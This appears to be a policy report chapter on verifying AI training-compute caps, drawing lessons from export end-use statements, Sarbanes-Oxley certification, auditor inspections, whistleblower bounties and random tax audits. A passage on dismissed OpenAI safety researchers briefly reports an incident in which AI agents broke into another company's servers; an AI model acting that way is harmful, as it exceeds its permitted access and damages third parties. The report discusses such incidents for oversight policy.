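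### Why a promise is harder to check than a record

An end-use statement is a promise about how the buyer will use the servers, whereas a developer certifying the compute in a finished training run reports a figure that is already fixed, even if only the developer knows it. If the servers turn up in China two years later, the buyer may have lied from the start, or may have gone bankrupt and sold them to someone who lied. Prosecutors have to show what the buyer intended when signing, or trace who broke the rules later.

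An inspection to check a promise about future use also goes out of date. An officer who finds all 100 servers in Malaysia has confirmed the promise for that day only, whereas an examiner who confirms the compute used in a finished training run doesn't have to check it again. Checking 800 chips every month for five years would take 48,000 confirmations, which is why automatic location checks are attractive despite their limits.

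The exporter is also repeating the buyer's promise. Each resale puts another company between the exporter and the chips, and some of those companies are beyond the reach of American courts. By contrast, a developer certifying its own training run has the logs and employs the engineers, so it can't easily claim ignorance. But export officials have the advantage that chips, unlike training logs, are physical objects that someone can count years later.

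For these reasons, false declarations are probably more common in the chip trade than they would be if domestic developers certified their past runs. The chip trade is a better guide to what would happen if an authority let developers promise, when they bought chips, never to use them for a run above the cap. That promise would be an end-use statement. The authority could use it for planning, but should still require a separate certificate after each run.

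## Securities: executives who certify the accounts

The chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies already sign a certificate much like the one a developer would sign after a training run. With each quarterly and annual report, they personally declare that the accounts are right. Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The former heads of both companies said they hadn't known. A personal signature also addresses the problem at Volkswagen, where shareholders paid most of the penalty for managers' decisions.

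### What the two executives sign

Under section 302 of the act, both executives certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important false statements, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the books. They must tell the auditor and a committee of directors about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, enforces section 302 through civil cases.

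Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. If the executive signs "willfully", which the section doesn't distinguish from signing knowingly, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

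Prosecutors must prove knowledge under section 906, so an executive who never asks where the figures came from is hard to convict. Exporters who ask their customers few questions are similarly protected. Section 302 narrows this gap for executives by requiring them to certify that they have designed controls to bring important information to them. An executive who arranged to hear nothing has signed a false statement about the controls, even if the accounts are right.

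### The layers underneath

Internal controls are mostly routine checks. For example, one employee enters a sale, another matches it to a delivery note, and a third approves the payment, so faking a sale takes several people. Under section 404 of the act, managers report every year on whether the controls work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

The auditor also checks the accounts themselves. The company still pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants paid theirs, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and the act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

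The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report each time. Its inspectors mainly check whether the evidence in the auditor's working papers supports its opinion. They don't recount the stock in the client's warehouse, so an inspection is a weaker test than the back-checks in Gujarat.

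### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

To find out how many false accounts get past all this, researchers have to estimate how many frauds nobody has discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to do this. The firm had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also looked for problems.

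In the published version of the study, the researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have influenced a company's decision to cheat.

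Let d be the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny exposes. The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds. On those assumptions, d is the rate of discovered fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

The estimate of d depends on what counts as fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed. For restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, it was 0.34 after the researchers removed clerical errors. New auditors were well placed to find both, so the researchers pooled them to get their best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

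They estimated total misconduct by taking the share of companies that were misbehaving in an average year between 1998 and 2005 and were later caught, and dividing it by d. The table shows the result with the best estimate of d and with the separate d for each kind of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Later caught | d for this kind | Total, using that d | Total, using d = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
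| Restatements, without clerical errors | 13.5% | 0.34 | 40% | 41% |
| Alleged securities fraud (shareholder lawsuits) | 3.4% | 0.47 | 7% | 10% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 2.6% | 0.52 | 5% | 8% |

The researchers' main estimate is 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. They prefer the lower d even for lawsuits, because many lawsuits concern things a new auditor would not find, such as undisclosed price-fixing. The 41% is less serious than it sounds, because it includes misreporting too minor to matter to investors.

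The 10% figure can serve as a rough false-compliance rate for large companies' reports. But more than half of the study period came before executives had to certify the accounts, and the study can't show whether the rate fell afterwards.

### How far to trust the estimate

Both assumptions could be wrong, and the errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose Andersen's clients committed k times as much fraud as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed only a share s of it. The researchers' ratio of 0.33 then equals d/(ks), where d is the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches, so the true d is 0.33 × k × s. If k is 1.5 and s is 1, ordinary scrutiny catches about half of all frauds, and the estimated yearly rate of securities fraud falls to about 7%. If k is 1 and s is 0.8, it catches about a quarter, and the estimated rate rises to 13%.

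Andersen's reputation makes a high k sound plausible. A jury convicted the firm in 2002, but for obstructing justice, not for bad auditing, and the Supreme Court later unanimously overturned the verdict. Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the two groups of companies between 1998 and 2000. Andersen's clients did not look more fraudulent on any of the eight measures they used. This supports the assumption, but four of the measures count only misconduct that eventually came out, and the other four are statistical scores based on the published accounts. If Andersen's clients were unusually good at hiding fraud, they might have looked clean on all eight.

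The two groups also had similar rates of discovered fraud from 2004 to 2006. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in those years. The comparison is less useful for judging how lenient Andersen was, because other firms were doing the audits by then.

Nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that calmer ones would have let pass, and Andersen's former clients may have been easier to sue. Either would make d look too low. The cases almost always settled, so courts rarely decided whether the executives had lied. The sample is also small, with only 21 frauds in the auditor-exposed group. The estimate has changed since the 2014 draft, in which one fraud in four came to light and one large company in seven committed fraud.

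Even so, ordinary scrutiny probably missed at least half of the frauds, although all the companies had professional auditors. The detection probability p is lower than d, because d includes unproven allegations.

### Did the signature change anything?

Early sworn certifications seem to have given investors no new information about most companies. In June 2002, a month before the act became law, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their latest accounts, most of them by 14 August. If the oath separated honest companies from dishonest ones, share prices should have reacted when executives signed or failed to sign. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) did find small gains at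 banks, whose assets are especially hard for outsiders to value, so the oath may have given investors some information where they knew least.

Companies changed how they flattered their profits after 2002. One method is to manipulate accruals, the income and costs that companies book before any cash changes hands and often have to estimate. Another is to change the business itself, for instance by postponing research or offering discounts in December to pull sales forward from January. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that the first method became less common after the act and the second more common. Accounts that record a December discount correctly are true, so an executive can certify them without fear of prison. Companies therefore seem to have replaced some of the false reporting with legal ways of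 managing their earnings.

Neither change is clearly due to the signature, because the act introduced certificates, controls and auditor inspections within a few years, just after scandals that had frightened the industry.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906, and they lost the best-known case. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and some testified that Scrushy had known about it. The defence argued that they had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, in a shareholders' lawsuit with a lower standard of proof, a judge held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. If testimony from confessed insiders could not convince a jury that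 the chief executive knew, the 20-year maximum sentence will rarely be much of a threat to a careful executive.

### Inspecting the auditors

The evidence for inspections is better, partly because only some auditors could be inspected. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some foreign governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. He found that the two groups did equally good work before inspections began, but that afterwards the auditors open to inspection did better audits, whether or not their own country had an audit regulator. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but those differences would not easily explain a gap that appeared only after inspections began.

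*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) also studied foreign auditors and found that their clients' accruals became more reliable after an inspection. Better accruals alone did not lead those companies to invest differently.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors identified more faults in an audit firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to declare more of its clients' controls inadequate. The additional failures went to clients that deserved them, so the auditors were not simply protecting themselves by failing clients indiscriminately. Audit fees also rose. The published version compares changes across audit firms and years, so a general tightening of standards after 2002 would not produce the result.

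Inspectors still find problems in many audits. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) reports that this rate, across all inspected firms, rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023 and then fell to 39% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

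| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These percentages don't measure how often accounts are false, because the board picks most of the audits for looking risky and an auditor can skip a test on books that are accurate. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the auditors' trade body, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. But if Dyck and colleagues are even roughly right about how much fraud goes undetected, the rarity of restatements is weak evidence that the accounts were correct.

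### An inspector under pressure

The combined deficiency rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so fast. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the chance of such a drop by luck was 1 in 14,000, and that the trend of earlier years would have produced a rate of 14 to 17%. Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to object, after which the board can remove findings. The four reports all had the same date the year before, but this time the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, which would fit a dispute over some of them.

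Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved considerably, so favouritism towards the Big Four can't be the whole explanation, although a board that was more lenient with every firm could be. A change in which audits the board selected could also lower the rate, even if the firms' work didn't improve. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the drafts secret.

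Kramer has reasons to suspect political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The SEC has also advertised jobs in a new Sarbanes-Oxley group, which raised suspicions that it plans to take over some of the board's work, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*.

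The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which he says could allow more inspections (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This would also let the firms influence where inspectors look, which is a step back towards self-certification. In June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it voted to relax the quality-control standard (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026).

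The board will survive for now. In November 2026 it approved a plan running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, so an auditor who did too little work would presumably be less likely to face enforcement if the client's accounts turned out to be accurate.

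Enforcement has fallen sharply. The SEC began 16 cases against public companies and their subsidiaries in the year to September 2026, down from 56 the year before and the fewest since the count began in fiscal 2010 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). Half of the 16 involved companies' reporting and disclosure. If 1% of about 2,750 large companies, the number in the Andersen study, committed fraud in a year, there would be about 28 cases to bring. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines halved to $17.6 million, CFO Dive reported.

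The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, says the agency no longer judges its enforcement by the number of cases. A Deloitte lawyer said investigations had not slowed significantly, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump*, and new ones can take years to become public. Some of the decline in cases may therefore be temporary. But executives who sign this year's accounts can see the decline and may conclude that p has fallen.

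### Which layer does the work

Of the four layers, inspection of auditors has the best evidence and is the one a government can weaken fastest. It improves the work of auditors, but they depend on the records that internal controls produce and can't check a sale that nobody wrote down. Auditors also miss a great deal, and it often takes an employee, a journalist or a short seller to expose a fraud.

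There is little evidence that the signature works on its own, but it has an indirect effect that studies of share prices would not detect. A chief executive can't check thousands of entries and doesn't want to go to prison for someone else's false ones. At many companies, the executives therefore require the heads of divisions to sign internal certificates first, and those managers often ask the same of the people below them. The demand eventually reaches someone who knows whether the figure is true. That person can still lie, but has to do it in writing and alone. The certificates also give the chief executive a good defence, because they support a claim to have been deceived by subordinates. HealthSouth's chief executive blamed his finance chiefs for the fraud there and was acquitted.

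The head of an AI company is in much the same position. Few chief executives could say from memory whether a run used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Whether they were certifying the figure to an AI regulator or reporting it in a financial filing, as one 2026 proposal suggests, they would ask the head of training, who would ask the engineers for the logs. Keeping such records in order costs money. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey that put the average company's cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley at $3.8 million a year, although a developer with a handful of large runs has far fewer transactions to track than a bank.

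If a compute certificate covered only the total, executives would have a reason not to find out the true number. A certificate modelled on section 302 would also have the executive certify that the company logs every large run and that the logs reach whoever adds them up. If the logs did not exist, prosecutors would have an easier case, because they would not have to prove that the executive knew the true number.

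## Whistleblower bounties

When a company signs a false certificate, some of its employees usually know, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. A whistleblower bounty gives them a reason to take that risk by paying them, usually with a share of the penalty or of the money the government recovers. The SEC runs one of the two main American schemes, and the other works through the courts.

### Tips to the SEC

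Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. An informant has to give the SEC original information before the agency asks for it. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the informant can claim 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Staff recommend an award or a denial, and the commissioners make the final decision.

An informant normally gets the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less, which corresponds to sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. In larger cases the commissioners choose the percentage. They pay more for important information, for help with the investigation and for also reporting the problem inside the company. They pay less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the year to September 2025 they cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement, according to the SEC's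 *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

That year the agency received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each. Most tips never lead to a claim. The agency turned down another 275 claimants, so about one in seven of those who got a decision won an award.

The total had been $255 million a year earlier, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025. Payouts then recovered slightly, but Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) found that the average award had never been smaller. An employee who reports a fraud today can't know how generous the commissioners will be when the case ends,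 perhaps years from now.

### Suing on the government's behalf

Under the False Claims Act, an informant can take the company to court. Congress passed the act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. It covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or knowingly avoids paying money they owe the government. Most of the money recovered under it comes from healthcare. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people, pays doctors and hospitals according to what they report having done, so each bill is a kind of self-certification.

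The informant hires a lawyer and files a *qui tam* suit in the government's name. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the department declines, the informant can continue alone. To win, they have to show that fraud is more likely than not. A losing defendant can owe three times the value of the false claims, plus penalties. The informant receives 15 to 25% of a settlement if the government joined and 25 to 30% if it didn't (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*).

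Suppose a hospital has overcharged Medicare by $10 million and has to pay $30 million. The informant gets between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the government joined, and up to $9 million if it didn't. Before suing, the informant has to weigh the chance of losing. Let s be the informant's share, π the probability of winning, R the recovery and C the informant's costs, including legal work and perhaps a lost career. A person who cares only about money sues if

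sπR > C.

With s = 0.2, π = 0.3 and R = $30 million, the left side is $1.8 million. An employee who expects to lose $2 million would keep quiet.

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, the most ever, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments also reached a record $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.3 billion came from whistleblowers' suits. The government hasn't collected all of the $6.8 billion, which includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug maker Janssen that is under appeal, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Whistleblowers received less money than before, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

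### Whether money brings out more cases

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who also studied Arthur Andersen's clients, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

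Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they are most likely to be able to sue for a bounty, and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for other differences between industries, but the percentages imply only about two dozen healthcare frauds, of which employees exposed about ten. The percentages also cover only frauds that came out, so they can't show how many would have stayed hidden without a bounty.

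The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees legal protection against retaliation but no bounty, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect. Their data cover only about two years after the act, which is a short time for employees to learn about a new right and use it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that protection alone will be enough for AI, where lawmakers have so far concentrated on it.

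A later study with a stronger design, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three appeals-court rulings made suits more rewarding for whistleblowers in some parts of the country, for instance by increasing the penalties they could share. Randomly selected judges made each ruling, which applied only to the districts under their court. The districts where bounties rose were therefore unlikely to be the ones where fraud was already growing.

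After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Those shares should have fallen if larger bounties had mainly attracted weak cases. The rulings only improved an existing bounty, so the study doesn't measure the effect of introducing one in an industry that has none.

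### Whether bounties deter fraud

Leder-Luis estimated how much Medicare saved when whistleblowers sued. Leder-Luis grouped dozens of suits into four cases, each about one type of overbilling, and estimated what Medicare would have spent on that type of care if nobody had sued. This estimate was based on other kinds of care where spending had once followed a similar path, sometimes in different years. In the five years after the suits, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less than estimated, even counting any extra spending on substitute treatments. The settlements were worth $1.9 billion. Federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on the whole whistleblower system in 2018.

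These were among the largest successful suits, so the typical suit probably saves much less. Some of the spending that the suits prevented could also have been on care that patients needed, although Leder-Luis found no sign of harm in the one treatment where the study checked patients' health. The savings came from the lawsuits themselves, so the government might have saved as much by suing on its own, if it had known about the fraud.

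The SEC's programme covered every listed company at once, which left no obvious comparison group for measuring its effect on accounting fraud. Berger and Lee used differences in state law to construct one. By 2010, 17 states and Washington, D.C., had their own False Claims Acts that could cover fraud against a state pension fund. Companies whose shares those funds owned already faced the risk that an informant would report them for a bounty, so the new federal programme changed less for them. The estimated probability of fraud at other companies fell by 12 to 22% relative to this group.

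Berger and Lee calculated that probability from the companies' published accounts, so the accounts may have come to look less suspicious without becoming more honest. But the state laws also seem to have reduced fraud, and by more where the bounties were larger, which suggests that the money itself mattered. Berger and Lee didn't estimate what the programme costs honest companies.

### Weak tips, bypassed managers and windfalls

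Bounties attract some useless tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in 2025, and the agency barred five claimants from the programme that year. Sending a tip costs almost nothing, whereas a lawsuit needs a lawyer who expects to win. *Noise Reduction* (Casey and Niblett) models how this difference can help the courts screen out weak information. The screening is imperfect. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an early version of the appeals-court study, reported that only 30% of suits ended in a settlement. But the final study found that larger bounties didn't lower the success rate.

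Businesses also complain that bounties encourage employees to go to the government before telling their managers. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, would limit employees who did this to 10% of the recovery. Heese and colleagues found that half of whistleblowers had reported inside the company first. Employees were less likely to do so at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Dey and colleagues found that larger bounties did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first, but they couldn't count complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit.

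At an AI developer, an internal report could lead to an honest mistake in a compute total being corrected within a day, but it could also give a dishonest manager time to delete the logs. The SEC's rule suits both situations fairly well because it pays more for internal reporting without requiring it.

The institute's complaint about confessions is harder to answer. An informant can continue a False Claims Act suit even after the company has reported the same facts to the government. Companies confess partly to get a lower penalty, and that discount is worth less if an employee can still sue for triple damages. Kaplow and Shavell's argument for lower penalties for violators who confess suggests ending the bounty once the company has made a full disclosure.

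Successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues collected $46.7 million on average. The institute wants to cap awards at $15 million, which it says would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. That is less than 1% of the $85 billion that the act has produced since 1986. A cap would be harmless if those informants would have come forward for $15 million, but nobody has tested whether they would.

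### What informants lose

Dyck and colleagues could name only 17 of the employees, and 82% of those said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Dey and colleagues took a much larger sample from court records. More than a third of the employees in it said their company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, from lawsuits in which they had a reason to describe the company badly.

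The same study used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues who had similar jobs. The whistleblowers' yearly income was about $6,500 lower in the long run, and their expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of losses. But the researchers inferred each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would show no loss. The expected reward is also an average, and many informants got nothing.

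An AI researcher may have much more to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Neither an expected reward of $140,000 nor the SEC's average award of $1.25 million would have made up for losing the shares.

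### Protection without pay at AI developers

None of the main AI whistleblower measures in the United States or the EU offers a bounty, as far as their sponsors and published terms show.

| Measure | Status | Protection | Payment to informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Certain safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | In force since August 2026 | People who report breaches of the act | None required |
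| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | US Senate bill from May 2025 | Employees who report breaches of law or serious dangers | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | AI whistleblowers, against retaliation | None in the sponsors' description |

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster might notice an undeclared training run and still fall outside it. Sayidali and colleagues add that the law covers warnings about danger only if the risk reaches its threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 also covers reports that a developer has violated it, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute.

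If an employee says a company has trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold and the company denies it, the employee may have to prove how much compute the company used just to show that the law applies.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation, but it doesn't require member states to pay rewards. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of the most powerful models, has had an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Anonymity is less useful if only six people at a developer knew about a training run, because managers can guess who sent the report.

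The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the bill, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the American proposals because many AI risks are still legal. Breaching a compute cap would itself be illegal, so for a cap that advantage would matter less than covering contractors, because a developer often rents its computers from another company.

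The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), includes a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the draft would turn the leading state rules on retaliation into national standards, and doesn't mention a reward. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so employees in California might have to rely on the federal protections.

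### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI gave few details but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

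The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He says talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals may discourage others from disagreeing openly.

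The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. An employer can have a real confidentiality rule and also enforce it selectively, and an outsider would need to see the internal investigation to tell. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company.

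If Korbak's account is right, the case exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but METR is none of these. A third-party auditor of compute declarations would probably also be a private organisation, and it would learn a lot from talking to engineers. Those engineers would need the same protection when answering an auditor's questions as when writing to a regulator.

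### Who would know about a breached cap

Anyone who knows how fast a cluster runs and how long a training run has occupied it can estimate the total compute used. The engineers who look after the run could do this, as could some of the staff who schedule the computers or pay the bill. If the developer rents its computers, people at the supplier could too.

The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five people and about 64% with 50. A developer that wanted to hide a run would therefore tell as few people as possible. It might describe the run to everyone else as a series of smaller experiments, so that most of the people working on it would believe they were under the cap.

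Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report wrongdoing. At Volkswagen, several engineers and managers kept the emissions cheating secret for years, until outsiders exposed it. Engineers who all fear the same manager, or all believe that their company has to win a race, may all stay silent.

An informant can provide evidence that no meter or electricity bill records, such as the message in which a manager ordered staff to report the lower figure. This would help the authority tell a lie from an honest mistake. However, the people with the best evidence may well have helped with the run. An authority that refused to pay anyone involved would lose many of these informants, so it would do better to reduce their awards, as the SEC does.

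### A share of what?

A False Claims Act suit requires a false claim for federal money or an unpaid debt to the government. A lie about a training run usually involves neither. The act might apply if the developer sold its models to a federal agency under a contract that required it to respect the cap. The Justice Department already uses the act against contractors that knowingly break cybersecurity requirements, and it could try the same argument here. The act could also apply if the law charged a fee for each unit of training compute, because a developer that under-reported a run would then owe the government money.

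The SEC could pay for a tip if a listed developer had misled investors about its compute. In other cases, a compute authority would need its own scheme, and a percentage of the fine would be a poor basis for awards. Thirty percent of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose, and the informant would get nothing under the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. But 10% of a $2 billion fine would be $200 million. Any percentage is also worthless if the developer goes bankrupt before paying. In one 2025 case, the SEC granted an award for information that had substantially advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

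A bounty set as a percentage of the fine also rewards employees for reporting late. A tip would be most valuable while the run was still below the cap, when the authority could stop it before a breach. But there might then be no fine to share, so an employee could collect far more by waiting until the model was finished.

A fixed payment would avoid these problems. The authority could promise, say, $5 million for information that it confirms about an undeclared or under-reported run, and a larger sum if the information arrives in time to stop a breach. It would need the money in advance. The SEC pays its awards from a fund built up from sanctions on earlier violators, which held about $319 million in September 2025. A new compute authority would not yet have collected any sanctions, so its first bounties would have to come from taxpayers or fees on developers.

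## Random audits of taxpayers and polluters

Whistleblower cases cover only the frauds that somebody decides to report, so they can't show how common fraud is. Tax authorities can measure this more directly by thoroughly auditing a random sample of tax returns and comparing what each person declared with what the auditors found. Environmental agencies in Norway and India have also chosen firms at random. Norway's agency compared what officials found with what firms said about themselves, and India's tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution.

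### What Americans leave off their tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, began its current programme of random audits in 2001. The first round covered about 46,000 returns, with extra ones from people with high incomes, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. The IRS uses the audits to estimate the tax gap, which is the tax that taxpayers owe but don't pay voluntarily and on time. In October 2024 it projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of the tax owed.

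Most of the tax gap comes from incorrect returns. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that taxpayers who filed on time understated what they owed by $539 billion. Another $94 billion was tax that people declared but didn't pay on time, and $63 billion was tax owed by people who filed no return.

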